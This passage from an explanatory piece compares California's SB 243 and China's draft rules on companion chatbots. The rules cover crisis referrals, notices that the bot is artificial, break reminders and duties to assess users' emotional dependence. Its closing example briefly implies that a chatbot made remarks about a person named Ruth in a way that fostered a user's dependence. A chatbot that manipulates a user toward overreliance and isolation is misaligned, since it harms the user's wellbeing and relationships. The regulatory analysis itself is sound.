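California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes a similar duty on suicide and self-harm and requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. For users the operator knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, but none of its main duties requires an operator to detect that a user is losing friends.

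In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not make it difficult to leave an emotional companion or make replacing social interaction a design goal. The final rules may word these duties differently.

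Of the three, the draft's duty to assess dependence comes closest to a legal requirement to detect overreliance, but it raises a privacy problem because the company would be keeping judgments about its users' mental states. Because the duty is to assess the user, a provider could also meet it with a classifier that reads only Nadia's messages and not what the chatbot said about Ruth.
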